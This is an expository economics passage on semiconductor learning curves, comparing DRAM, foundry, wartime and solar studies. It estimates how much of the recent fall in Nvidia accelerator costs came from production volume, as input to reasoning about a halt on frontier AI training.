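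Siebert also disagrees with Irwin and Klenow about whether learning carries over from one chip generation to the next. In the 2010 paper, Siebert found that each doubling of a firm's output of 64K chips cut the cost of its 256K chips by 12.7%, whereas Irwin and Klenow had found no carry-over between these two generations. Both studies used Dataquest's records. The most likely reason for the difference is that Siebert gave earlier experience a separate term, which allowed it to lower the new chip's whole cost curve. But Siebert found no benefit from experience two generations back, which is consistent with Cabral and Leiblein's finding that only experience with the immediately preceding process made chipmakers more likely to adopt a new one.

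How much learning carries over between chip generations may also depend on the product. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data without power. Gruber agreed that firms learn mostly from their own production and that a rival's nationality matters little, but found that learning between generations was "pervasive".

### Newer estimates from foundries

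All of these DRAM studies use data from 1996 or earlier. The main recent work is on logic. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) excludes memory and uses a survey of chip designers who buy wafers from foundries. The survey has 17,089 responses from 2004 to 2019 and covers about a fifth of the wafers that such companies bought.

The foundry study follows Irwin and Klenow's method, but its estimated learning rate depends heavily on whose output counts as experience. In the February 2026 revision, the rate is 4.5% if a foundry learns only from its own output on the same process, 12.4% if its output on other processes also counts, and 22.3% if foreign foundries' output counts too. In the 22.3% estimate, a foreign wafer adds about a seventh as much experience as a wafer the foundry makes itself on the same process, and a wafer it makes on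 a different process adds about 18% as much.

The rate rises because of latecomers' prices. Chinese foundries, for example, started selling 90 nm wafers for less than the Taiwanese and Japanese pioneers charged, and their prices then fell slowly. A latecomer considered alone seems to learn very little, but its low starting price and slow decline both make sense if it inherited much of the pioneers' experience. Goldberg and colleagues control for wages and lasting differences between countries, but they can't rule out that governments subsidised the first years of production.

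They also caution that the spillover may partly be general technical progress. A better lithography machine from ASML, the Dutch equipment supplier, lowers costs at every foundry that buys one. In the model, this would count as learning from foreign output even if ASML's own research caused it.

The estimates have changed a lot between versions. The first version used data to 2015 and had learning rates of 3.4% for a single process and 4.7% with a firm's other processes included, according to NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024). In October 2025 Goldberg presented rates of 10% and 12%, and 44% (95% confidence interval 21% to 60%) with foreign output included. The current estimate of 22.3% has an interval of 16% to 28% and agrees well with the DRAM average, but such large revisions are a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

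The survey also records the price of a wafer, but most learning in a chip factory raises the number of good dies per wafer. Contracts often guarantee a minimum yield, and the buyer gains from any improvement above it. The cost of a working die may therefore have fallen faster than these rates suggest.

The weight on experience with other processes conflicts with Irwin and Klenow's finding that almost no learning carried over between DRAM generations. It is consistent with TSMC's statement on an earnings call that an improved version of its 7 nm process would "ride on N7 learning". Learning might carry over more at foundries because they often develop a new process by modifying the last one, although DRAM makers do this too.

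### From ordinary DRAM to HBM

Nobody can yet repeat Irwin and Klenow's analysis for HBM. Their formula assumes that makers have spare capacity, which was plausible when the industry was using 43% to 78% of its wafer capacity, but memory makers are short of capacity in 2026. The formula also assumes a single market price, while SK Hynix reportedly plans to charge three buyers different prices for HBM4.

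Applying this method anyway would greatly overstate costs. It implies that a maker with a third of the market has costs equal to 81% of its price, or about $570 for a $700 stack, whereas the Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of Samsung's margin implies costs of $280 to $350. The assumption that makers compete independently might also fail, since DRAM makers have formed a price cartel before, which is the subject of *Collusion Along the Learning Curve* (Asmat, 2019).

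Any learning rate for HBM has to be inferred from studies of other chips. Within one generation, 20% is a sensible starting point, because HBM is made of DRAM dies and studies of both DRAM and foundry production found rates of about 20%. The estimates vary enough that 10% and 30% are also plausible. None of the studies measured stacking or bonding, and these steps could well improve faster than die production while their yields are low.

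Spillovers should matter less in HBM because so few firms make it. Using Irwin and Klenow's weights, one of 18 equal DRAM makers gets only 16% of its experience from its own production, but one of three equal HBM makers gets more than 60%. The true share could be higher, because SK Hynix bonds its stacks differently from Samsung and Micron, and a rival's practice with another method is less useful. Equipment suppliers and large customers that deal with several makers increase spillovers by carrying solutions from one to another.

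How much production experience carries over to a new memory generation depends on which parts of the process the maker keeps. SK Hynix kept its older DRAM process for HBM4, so the dies could start with much of their cost reduction already achieved, while the new stack had achieved little.

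## Whether volume causes costs to fall

Any forecast that a halt would keep chips expensive assumes that making more chips causes their cost to fall. The learning rates for memory chips don't prove this. They come mostly from periods when output, research spending and equipment quality were rising together, so the decline in costs that economists attribute to output may have had another cause. If so, a cut in volume would slow the decline less than the curve predicts.

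### Steady growth makes the two laws identical

Suppose cumulative output grows at a steady rate r, so that after t years

Z = Z₀ · e^(r·t)

Putting this into Wright's law, c = c₀ · Z^(−α), gives

c = c₀ · Z₀^(−α) · e^(−α·r·t)

Every factor except the last is constant, so cost falls exponentially with time at the rate α·r, which is the general form of Moore's law.

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose cost falls at a steady rate μ for reasons unrelated to output, while cumulative output grows at the rate r. A plot of cost against cumulative output will then show a flawless experience curve with exponent μ/r, although output had no effect. A product that gets 20% cheaper every year will appear to have a learning rate of 20% if its cumulative output happens to double every year, and 32% if its cumulative output grows by half. Sahal was the first to point out this equivalence, in 1979,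 according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*

The 2017 paper estimated the three rates for 51 products and technologies. Three of these four are the closest to computing hardware, and the fourth, solar modules, is a standard example of an experience curve. The rates are continuous rates per year.

| Product | Years of data | Growth of cumulative output (r) | Exponent (α) | α·r | Observed decline in cost |
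|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 41 | 0.318 | 0.380 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| DRAM | 37 | 0.634 | 0.680 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Transistors | 38 | 0.582 | 0.849 | 0.494 | 0.498 |
| Hard disk drives | 19 | 0.608 | 0.911 | 0.554 | 0.593 |

The last two columns nearly match because cumulative output grew steadily. The DRAM exponent corresponds to a learning rate of 38%, almost twice Irwin and Klenow's average, probably because the series spans many generations.

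Cumulative output grows steadily even when annual output doesn't, because each year adds to everything made before. If annual output grows at an average rate g with standard deviation σ, the growth of cumulative output has a standard deviation of roughly

σ · √tanh(g/2)

For DRAM, σ was 0.253 and the formula gives 0.139, close to the 0.133 in the data. For a product whose output grows 10% a year, the fluctuations shrink by almost four fifths. Statisticians need those fluctuations to separate the effect of output from that of time, because without them output and time explain the data about equally well. The yearly changes in DRAM's cost that time doesn't explain have a standard deviation of 0.383, compared with 0.380 for those that cumulative output doesn't explain.

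### Forecasts of costs already known

The 2017 study compared Wright's law with Moore's by fitting each to six years of data at a time, forecasting costs up to 20 years ahead, and checking the forecasts against actual costs. Its Wright's law forecasts used the true figures for later output, which no real forecaster would have. Even with this advantage, they were only slightly better than the Moore's law forecasts. When one forecast was too high, the other was usually too high by a similar amount.

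*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) had already made a similar comparison, testing six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula proposed by the economist Goddard, which used only annual output and so represented pure economies of scale, did worse over short periods. Nagy and colleagues concluded that cumulative output carries information that annual output lacks. But Goddard's formula was not much worse overall, which suggests that scale matters too.

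Nagy and colleagues tested a formula, suggested by the economist William Nordhaus, that uses both cumulative output and time. It fitted past data well, but they dropped it from the main comparison because its forecast errors were so large and erratic. Fitting the formula means dividing one smooth decline in cost between two causes that also change smoothly, and a small error in that division becomes a large one when a forecaster extends it into the future.

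Other researchers have reached firmer but opposing conclusions. In 2008 Alberth found experience curves far superior to a time trend. In 2016 Magee and colleagues found that costs had fallen exponentially even in fields where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially.

None of these tests is a good guide to how a halt would affect costs, because output seldom shrank. The 2017 study kept only products whose output grew over the period, and Nagy and colleagues acknowledged that annual output rarely fell by much in their data. The tests therefore compared the two laws mainly under conditions where they make the same prediction.

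### When lower costs raise demand

Cheaper products sell better, so a fall in cost can cause a rise in output. A plot of cost against cumulative output looks much the same whichever one caused the other.

Nordhaus worked out the size of the resulting error in 2014. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out the model in two equations, written here with α for the true experience exponent:

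c = c₀ · Z^(−α) · e^(−g·t)

Q = Q₀ · c^(−ε) · e^(d·t)

Q is annual output, and ε is the elasticity of demand. Cost falls at rate g for reasons unrelated to output, and demand grows at rate d for reasons unrelated to price. The model assumes that price equals unit cost.

In steady growth, cumulative output grows at the same rate as annual output. Call that rate r. By the first equation, cost falls at the rate α·r + g. By the second, output grows at ε times that rate, plus d. Solving the two together gives

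r = (d + ε·g) / (1 − α·ε)

rate of cost decline = (g + α·d) / (1 − α·ε)

A researcher who plots cost against cumulative output, and leaves out time, measures the ratio of the two:

apparent exponent = (g + α·d) / (d + ε·g)

This equals the true exponent only if g is zero or α·ε equals 1. When α·ε is below 1, which the model needs for steady growth, any outside progress makes learning look faster than it is.

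With an elasticity of 1.8, the value Irwin and Klenow used for DRAM, and g and d both at 10% a year, a product with no learning appears to have a learning rate of 22%. A true rate of 10% appears as 25%, and a true rate of 20% as 28%. An apparent rate in the twenties could therefore come from almost any amount of learning. If demand grew only because prices fell (d = 0), the apparent exponent would be 1/ε whatever the true rate was, so it would measure only how buyers respond to price.

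Adding a time trend to the regression should remove the error, but in most data sets it makes the estimates unstable. In Nordhaus's results, some exponents changed more than tenfold once the regression included time, and many fell far outside the plausible range. Irwin and Klenow's estimates for the newer DRAM generations had the same problem. Thompson (2012) found in simulations that if demand responds to price, a standard regression can show an effect of experience even when cost depends only on time and random shocks that persist from year to year.

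### Plant size, research and inputs

Larger plants often make each unit more cheaply, and firms build them as output grows. These savings disappear when orders fall and return when orders recover. The American Liberty ships of the Second World War show how easily investment can be mistaken for learning. In 1965 Rapping credited the sharp fall in labour hours per ship to experience, but in 2001 Thompson used better data on the shipyards' equipment and found that extra capital explained most of the improvement. A workshop summary from the National Academies lists larger factories, devices and installations among the sources of falling costs in renewable energy. It also lists cases in which costs rose with experience, including the Lockheed TriStar airliner and nuclear reactors in the United States and France.

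Research is harder to separate from volume, because firms do more of it on products they expect to sell in quantity. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, used one large American company's detailed cost and research records to study 221 of its speciality chemicals. Cumulative output and cost were most strongly linked for chemicals on which the company had run specific projects, particularly research into the production process. Production experience had mostly not prompted or guided that research. Managers chose projects based on expected sales, which were related to past output.

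This would change both the size and the timing of a halt's effect. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would save $2 on every chip. The project is worth funding if the firm expects to sell more than 5 million chips. If a halt cut expected sales to 3 million, the firm would cancel the project and its costs would stay higher, even though its workers had lost no skills. This could happen as soon as managers revised their forecasts, before production fell. If they believed the halt would be short, they might keep the project going.

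Some technologies have improved before anyone produced them commercially. According to Funk's later account in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology), *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) covered 13 science-based technologies, and most of the rapid gains came from creating new materials. Yields on TSMC's test chips also rose long before the processes had commercial output. But progress in a laboratory doesn't show that a mature production line would keep improving without orders, because early research has many large gains available, while the faults left on a mature line tend to be small and hard to detect.

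Input prices can also affect the shape of a cost curve. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* breaks down the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006. The share of coal's energy that power plants converted into electricity rose from less than 3% to about a third, which cut the fuel cost of each kilowatt-hour. Average efficiency stopped rising around 1960. The price of coal fluctuated for more than a century without a lasting trend, so it set a minimum cost for electricity that more experience in building plants could not lower. Conversely, if an input gets cheaper for unrelated reasons while output grows, an experience curve will overstate the effect of experience.

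In a regression, a time trend stands for whatever improved steadily without depending on the product's own output, such as better machines from suppliers or discoveries in other industries. In 1993 Bahk and Gort found that the effect of time in their factory data vanished, or even reversed, once they accounted for the age of each plant's equipment. Chip factories also make much of their progress by buying newer equipment. A halt might barely slow the part of the cost decline that comes from better equipment, if equipment makers still had enough customers.

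### Military production in the Second World War

To find out whether output lowers cost, economists need output to change for reasons unrelated to cost. American production during the Second World War comes close to meeting this condition. A review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". The government's criteria for placing military contracts had still included price in 1940, but the list that the War Production Board issued in March 1942 put speed of delivery first and left price out.

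Output also rose, levelled off and fell as the war went on, so cumulative output was less closely correlated with time than usual. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.86 in Lafond and colleagues' three data sets. In an earlier study of the chemical industry, the corresponding figures all exceeded 0.9.

For each of three data sets, Lafond and colleagues estimated how cost changed with cumulative output, with and without a time trend common to all the products. The first data set has monthly labour hours for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles, including 23 series from Ford's archives. The second has unit costs for 523 military products at two dates, partly from a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. The third has price indices for contracts with branches of the War Department. The learning rates below are calculated from the exponents they estimated.

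| Data | Learning rate without time trend | Learning rate with time trend | Share of decline due to time | Share left for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% | 67% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% | 40% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% | 46% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version of the study, keeps the earlier conclusion that, overall, experience and outside progress contributed about equally to falling costs. Annual output had almost no further effect once the regression included experience and time, so economies of scale seem to have mattered little.

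The three results deserve different weight. Experience plays the largest role in the labour-hours result, but hours can also fall because a factory buys machines, and the data come overwhelmingly from aircraft, which improved unusually fast. The contract prices are weaker evidence because the effect of experience is not statistically significant once the regression includes time, and it disappears if each branch has its own time trend. The unit costs, which give the lowest learning rate, are the most relevant to a forecast about chips because they cover the widest range of products and the whole cost of each.

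Lafond and colleagues had to estimate how much experience firms had before the war. They estimated that American factories had built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and 300,000 during it, so they credited each model with prior output equal to 20% of its wartime total. Other assumptions often attributed more of the decline in costs to time, but only implausible assumptions raised time's share above about 70%. They also lacked monthly data on research spending for each product. Wartime research grew quickly, so the estimated effects of both time and experience may include some of the effect of research.

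Individual factories could differ greatly from the average. Ford's production of the M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet labour hours per car kept falling. This counts against economies of scale as the main cause. It fits Wright's law, because cumulative output was still growing, but it fits a time trend just as well. Mishina, by contrast, found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant stopped growing when the plant scaled down production, and rejected cumulative output as the cause of the earlier gains. Lafond and colleagues report that the B-17 pattern did not hold across their data.

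The wartime results suggest roughly how much to reduce a measured learning rate. Including time reduced the exponent by 14% for labour hours and by 44% for both unit costs and contract prices. The same reductions would turn a measured rate of 20% into a causal rate of 17% or 12%. Adding a time trend changed Irwin and Klenow's average DRAM estimate slightly less, but their data could not separate the effects of output and time nearly as well.

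The comparison with chips has limits. Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in huge numbers, whereas accelerator designs change every year or two. Firms also had less reason to cut costs, because the government renegotiated contracts afterwards to leave them what it considered a fair profit, typically between 5% and 13%. A chipmaker keeps more of what it saves, so it might learn faster from the same output. Some of the progress that Lafond and colleagues attribute to time may also have come from the overall growth in war production, for example through skills and methods that spread between industries. They checked for this by adding total war production to the regression, but found no consistent effect.

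### Testing the premise on chips

Slumps in the chip industry, such as those of 2001, 2009 and 2023, may offer a similar test. Buyers cancel orders for reasons that have little to do with how well a factory runs, and the factory's output falls. Prices can't be used for this test because a glut cuts margins. Even production costs would be misleading, because a half-empty factory spreads the same fixed costs over fewer wafers.

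Suppose a factory's cumulative output on one process equals two years of production at its current rate. A normal year adds 50% to the total, and at a 20% learning rate costs fall by 12%. If a slump cuts the year's output by a fifth, cumulative output grows by 40% and learning lowers costs by 10%, about two percentage points less than in a normal year. But if 60% of the factory's costs are fixed, spreading them over a fifth fewer wafers raises unit cost by 15%, which completely hides the effect of learning.

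Measuring yield avoids the problem of fixed costs, but a slump can affect yield through engineering effort as well as output. A factory with idle machines can run more experiments, while one that lays off engineers will run fewer. A researcher would therefore need to know what each factory did with its staff. A product early in its life would give the clearest result, because its cumulative output is still small and a lost year makes a large difference to that total.

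Two episodes in memory chips come closer to a change in volume imposed from outside, but neither establishes whether volume causes costs to fall. Economists have only inferred the 1986 trade agreement's effect on Japanese makers' costs from prices. SK Hynix's HBM4 yield was better than planned after Nvidia delayed Rubin, but this is weak evidence from a single firm.

### Experience curves as planning tools

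People who use experience curves for planning reply that they don't need to know exactly why costs fall. Way and colleagues, who apply the curves to investment in competing technologies, treat them as a summary of every effect that grows with experience, including learning on the job. They acknowledge that the real causal mechanism is more complicated than their model. In 2015, Witajewski-Baltvilks and colleagues worked out conditions under which climate-policy models can use an experience exponent even though experience is only a proxy for the ultimate causes.

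The forecasting record supports part of this reply. A simple curve predicts fairly well while growth continues, and a more realistic formula can predict worse, as Nordhaus's did in the tests by Nagy and colleagues. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* notes that when growth continues as before, a time trend is simpler than Wright's law and almost as accurate. Wright's law is more useful when someone can choose how much to produce, which is also when causation matters most. According to the paper, the correlation between cost and cumulative output is well established but the causal link is not.

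An inflated exponent can lead a planner to choose a badly wrong mix of investments. In the model Way and colleagues use, investing in a technology makes it cheaper, which favours putting most of the money into one option, while uncertainty favours spreading it. In some cases, a small change in one assumption, such as the learning rate, moves the best plan from mostly one technology to mostly the other. The errors Nordhaus identified are easily large enough to cause such a shift.

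The reply is more convincing for a subsidy than for a halt. A subsidy raises orders, and firms respond by building larger plants, funding more research and buying newer machines. A curve that combines these responses can still give a reasonable forecast, because they happen together, as they did in the past. A halt on frontier training might separate them. Accelerator orders could collapse while phone makers went on paying for new logic processes, or a government might restrict chip research and leave production alone. A planner forecasting costs in either case would need separate estimates of the effects of output, research and equipment, which a single exponent fitted to years of growth can't provide.

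## How much of the past decline came from volume

Outsiders can only roughly separate the effects of output, research and equipment on accelerator costs. The best starting point is two successive Nvidia products, the H200 and the B200, because analysts have published production costs for both.

### The fall in price

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected data on 102 data-centre GPUs (the type of accelerator Nvidia sells) released between the mid-2000s and 2025. They fitted an exponential trend to each measure, using release prices unadjusted for inflation.

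| Measure | Growth per year | Growth per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62.3% | 40.8% |
| 32-bit speed | 51.4% | 31.3% |
| Memory capacity | 23.4% | 9.0% |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 7.8% |
| Release price | 14.8% | |

16-bit speed per dollar rises 40.8% a year, so the price of a given speed halves about every two years. The price of a gigabyte on the same products falls only 8% a year. The share of the decline that came from volume therefore depends on which price is measured. The estimates below are for 16-bit speed, which improved fastest.

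Much of that improvement came in jumps. Nvidia added 16-bit circuits in 2016 and Tensor Cores, which multiply whole matrices, in 2017. Together they made 16-bit work roughly ten times faster. Factory experience can't produce a jump like that. The trends also exclude any learning within a generation, because they use each chip's price at release.

Epoch AI instead tracks how much computing speed buyers got per dollar each quarter. After inflation, speed per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as Blackwell chips replaced the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

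Hopper's speed per dollar rose 25% between early 2023 and late 2025, while Nvidia sold about 4 million of the chips. Part of that gain is general inflation, since by Epoch AI's figures the price fell only from $30,000 to $26,000. The GB200, a B200 sold with Nvidia's own processor, gave buyers 76% more speed per dollar than Hopper did at its final price, a larger gain than Hopper made in about three years of production.

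But these prices are very weak evidence of how much manufacturers learned. An H200 costs about $3,480 to make. If that cost had halved and Nvidia had passed on the full saving, the price of a $26,000 chip would have fallen by only 7%.

The estimate also depends on how speed is measured. Epoch AI multiplies speed by the number of bits in each number, so lower precision does not count as progress by itself. It rates the newer GB300 at 2.33 times Hopper's speed per dollar. However, NVIDIA lists the B300 board at 1.5 times the B200's speed only at 4 bits, and at the same speed at 16 bits. At 16 bits, the GB300 would score about 1.55, below the GB200's 1.76, because it costs more.

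### Production cost of the H200 and B200

Epoch AI puts the cost of an H200 at $3,480 in its data on chip components, and that of a B200 at about $6,400 in a separate study. Comparing them requires dividing each cost by the chip's speed. NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* gives 36 petaflops (36 thousand trillion operations per second) for eight B200s at 16 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the speed on paper. The dense speed, without that shortcut, is 2.25 petaflops per chip, which Lockwood also lists. Epoch AI's price data imply about 0.99 petaflops for the H100, and the H200's speed should be similar because the two chips differ mainly in memory.

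The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and 4.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The B200 has 192 gigabytes and 8 terabytes per second.

| | H200 | B200 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production cost | $3,480 | $6,400 | +84% |
| Cost per petaflops, dense 16-bit | $3,520 | $2,840 | −19% |
| Cost per gigabyte of capacity | $24.70 | $33.30 | +35% |
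| Cost per terabyte per second | $725 | $800 | +10% |

Computation became about a fifth cheaper to produce, while memory capacity and bandwidth became more expensive. The fall in cost per petaflops could be anywhere from 8% to 28%, because Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs between $5,700 and $7,300 to produce. The two cost totals also come from different models, so some of the difference between them could be due to the models rather than a real change in cost.

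The Raymond James figures provide a check because one analyst estimated the cost of both chips, at $3,100 for an H100 and $6,000 for a B200. The cost per petaflops fell 15%. The costs per unit of memory capacity and bandwidth also fell, by 19% each, because the H100 carries only 80 gigabytes. The result for memory therefore depends on which Hopper chip is the baseline, while the result for speed hardly changes.

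Either fall is small compared with the price trend. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in late 2022 and the B200 in late 2024. Over those two years, the trend found by Del Sozzo and colleagues would have halved the price of 16-bit speed.

The price of computation fell faster than its cost partly because Nvidia's markup shrank. Hopper's final price was about 7.5 times the cost of an H200. Epoch AI puts the GB200's price at $33,000 to $42,000, which is closer to six times the cost of a B200. The GB200 runs about 10% faster than a standalone B200. If Nvidia had kept Hopper's markup, the price of computation would have fallen about 27% from Hopper to the GB200 instead of 43%. This comparison probably understates the drop in markup, because the GB200's price includes some server parts.

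Customers who can use less precise numbers gained far more. The B200 runs at 9 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper does not support. Hopper's fastest format uses 8 bits and is about twice as fast as its 16-bit format. For work that can use 4-bit numbers, the production cost per petaflops fell by about 60%, and all of the extra saving came from design.

### A method from solar power

*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) examines a much larger fall in cost. Solar modules cost $29.07 per watt in 1980 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. Kavlak and colleagues wrote the cost as an equation in measurable quantities, such as efficiency, silicon use, plant size and yield, and then calculated how much each had contributed to the fall.

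The difficulty is that these factors multiply each other. Suppose better yield halves a cost of $100, and a better design halves it again to $25. Whichever change the analyst counts first gets credit for $50, and the other gets $25. The method removes this dependence on order by treating the changes as simultaneous. If one component of cost moves from C₁ to C₂, and a variable multiplies that component by g₁ at the start and g₂ at the end, then

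contribution = [(C₂ − C₁) / (ln C₂ − ln C₁)] · ln(g₂ / g₁)

In the example, each cause gets $37.50. To find a variable's total contribution, an analyst adds up its contributions across all the components it affects. The totals for all the variables sum exactly to the overall change.

Better module efficiency accounted for 23% of the fall in solar costs, cheaper materials other than silicon for 21%, larger plants for 11%, and a rise in yield from 75% to 95% for 7%. Kavlak and colleagues then assigned each variable to the kind of activity behind it. They attributed 59% of the fall to research and development, 22% to economies of scale and 7% to learning by doing.

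Learning by doing here covers only small improvements from repeated, routine production, and yield was the only variable in that category. If larger wafers and lower silicon use had also come from routine production, the share of learning by doing would be about a third. The boundary between learning by doing and research is even harder to draw in chipmaking, because engineers raise yields largely through deliberate experiments, which Kavlak and colleagues would probably count as research.

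A growing market can lower costs in other ways too. Kavlak and colleagues assumed that private firms did half of the effective research and that demand for modules prompted it. Counting that research along with economies of scale and learning by doing, they attributed about 60% of the decline to policies that expanded the market. If private research were not counted as an effect of those policies, the share would be roughly a third.

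Such results depend on the cost equation. An earlier study by Nemet attributed 46% of the decline from 1980 to 2001 to plant size, while Kavlak and colleagues attributed 8%. In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, Green (2019) objected that the approach itself overlooks chance encounters between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. An equation that shows efficiency mattered still can't show whether efficiency would have improved in a smaller industry.

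### Where the saving on the B200 came from

The same method works on the H200 and B200, starting with speed. Hopper's logic die has 80 billion transistors on 814 mm². Each of the B200's two dies has 104 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, on about 800 mm². The 2.27-fold rise in 16-bit speed is then the product of three ratios:

2.27 = 1.97 (silicon area) × 1.32 (transistors per mm²) × 0.87 (speed per transistor)

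Most of the extra speed came from using twice as much silicon. The 32% rise in density is uncertain because the B200's die size is an estimate. If each die were 850 mm², about the largest a lithography machine can print, the rise would be 25%. Speed per transistor fell by 13% at 16 bits because the new design also uses transistors for other things, including 4-bit arithmetic and the link between the two dies.

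Splitting the cost takes more assumptions. Suppose memory cost $15 per gigabyte on both chips, and the H200's single die cost half as much as the B200's pair. Suppose also that 97% of H200 packages worked, which is the middle of Epoch AI's range for the older CoWoS-S process. For the B200, Epoch AI's central estimate of the scrap implies that 79% worked. These assumptions leave about $840 of the H200's cost for packaging and the board, which seems reasonable.

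| Change from H200 to B200 | Effect on cost per petaflops |
|---|---|
| More silicon area | −$1,810 |
| Denser transistors | −$880 |
| Lower 16-bit speed per transistor | +$430 |
| More memory per chip | +$600 |
| More expensive packaging, board and other parts | +$510 |
| Lower packaging yield | +$480 |
| Total | −$670 |

Adding silicon lowers the cost per petaflops because logic is a small part of the total cost. Doubling the silicon doubles the cost of logic but spreads the cost of the memory, packaging and board over twice as much computing. Nvidia offset some of that saving by adding memory and using a larger, more complicated package. With those costs included, the bigger package saved about $700 per petaflops, and greater density saved $880.

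Yield made the B200 more expensive, even though it is the variable that production experience should improve most directly. TSMC had nearly perfected CoWoS-S packaging, but the B200 needed CoWoS-L. The calculation assumes the same yield for the logic dies of both chips, which is plausible because both are made on TSMC's 5 nm family of processes.

Production experience may still have contributed, because nearly all of the B200's cost advantage over the H200 depended on raising the packaging yield. At a 65% yield, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the B200 would have cost $3,420 per petaflops, only 3% less than the H200. At 95%, the top of the range, it would have cost 31% less.

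But without the new design, there would have been almost nothing left to gain, because the H200's packaging was already close to perfect. The saving depended on both, so any percentage credited to either one is partly a matter of convention.

### How much output grew

CoWoS capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its estimates of Nvidia's consumption and share imply total annual capacity of about 350,000 wafers in 2024 and 640,000 in 2025. Output was probably a little lower, since accelerator designers used between 83% and 99% of capacity in each quarter of 2025.

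HBM revenue rose from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Quarterly revenue rose from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Revenue is a poor substitute for a count of stacks, but Epoch AI does not estimate the total in gigabytes.

Dividing Epoch AI's spending figures by its prices gives sales of about 0.9 million Hopper chips in 2023, excluding versions for China. On the same basis, Nvidia sold 2.9 million Hopper and Blackwell chips in 2024 and 3.9 million in 2025. These estimates fit fairly well with a statement by Nvidia's chief executive that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. In most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end is about twice the lower end.

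Counting doublings also requires the output before 2024, which nobody has published in full. The table assumes that earlier CoWoS and HBM output equalled one to two years of production at the rate around the start of 2024. For GPUs, the lower figure counts only Hopper, and the higher one adds about a million older A100s.

| Series | Before 2024 (assumed) | 2024 | 2025 | Doublings in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
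| CoWoS wafers | 170,000–350,000 | 350,000 | 640,000 | 1.9–2.7 |
| HBM revenue | $10–20 billion | $18 billion | $35 billion | 1.9–2.7 |
| Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | 0.9–1.9 million | 2.9 million | 3.9 million | 2.2–3.1 |

All three series doubled two to three times. Doublings have since slowed because the totals are already large. If CoWoS capacity reaches the forecast 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, that year will add about a million wafers, which is not enough to double the total.

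Computing power grows faster than any of these series. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which is 1.6 doublings, while the cumulative number of Hopper and Blackwell chips doubled once. Broadcom's shipments of Google's accelerators, called TPUs, rose about 65% in units between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The difference came from a shift to more powerful chips, and counting that difference as output would attribute design improvements to experience.

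### Predicted and observed declines

Two doublings of cumulative production at a 20% learning rate cut cost by 36%, and three cut it by 49%. Over the same two years, from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, the speed per dollar of the average purchase in Epoch AI's data rose from about 0.9 to 2.3 times that of a late-model H100, so the price of computation fell about 62%.

In logarithms, the predicted decline is 47–70% of the observed decline. This comparison uses logarithms, which add, because successive cuts multiply and comparing percentages directly is therefore misleading. With a lower learning rate of 12–17%, the range suggested by the wartime evidence on causation, the predicted decline is 27–58% of the observed decline.

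Even the lower range probably overstates the effect of production experience. A learning rate for dies or memory stacks implies that each physical unit gets cheaper, yet the cost of a whole accelerator rose 84% from the H200 to the B200. The price of computation fell because each chip did more of it. Epoch AI's price measure also includes Nvidia's shrinking markup and the GB300's 4-bit speed, which are unrelated to production experience.

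The prediction can also be compared with the fall in production cost. Cumulative volume roughly doubled between the middle of 2024 and the middle of 2025, when Blackwell replaced Hopper. A learning rate of 20% per doubling therefore predicts a fall of about 20%, and the cost per petaflops fell by 19%. The match is a coincidence, because the same doubling also predicts a 20% fall in the cost per gigabyte of capacity, which rose by a third.

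### An estimate of volume's share

The ranges below are this reference's own estimates and depend on judgement as well as arithmetic. They refer to the fall in the production cost of 16-bit computation across recent Nvidia generations, measured in logarithms.

| Source of the decline | Share |
|---|---|
| Direct: better yields and other production experience | 5–25% |
| Indirect: research, design and larger factories that accelerator sales paid for | 20–50% |
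| Progress that did not depend on accelerator volume | 25–75% |

The bottom of the direct range is close to solar's 7% for learning by doing. A lower figure is possible, since yield raised the cost of the B200 relative to the H200, but that comparison starts from a nearly perfected process and leaves out how much early Blackwell packages cost. The top is roughly what two doublings at a 12% learning rate would explain. The true figure is more likely in the lower half, because some of the recovery in packaging yield came from redesign.

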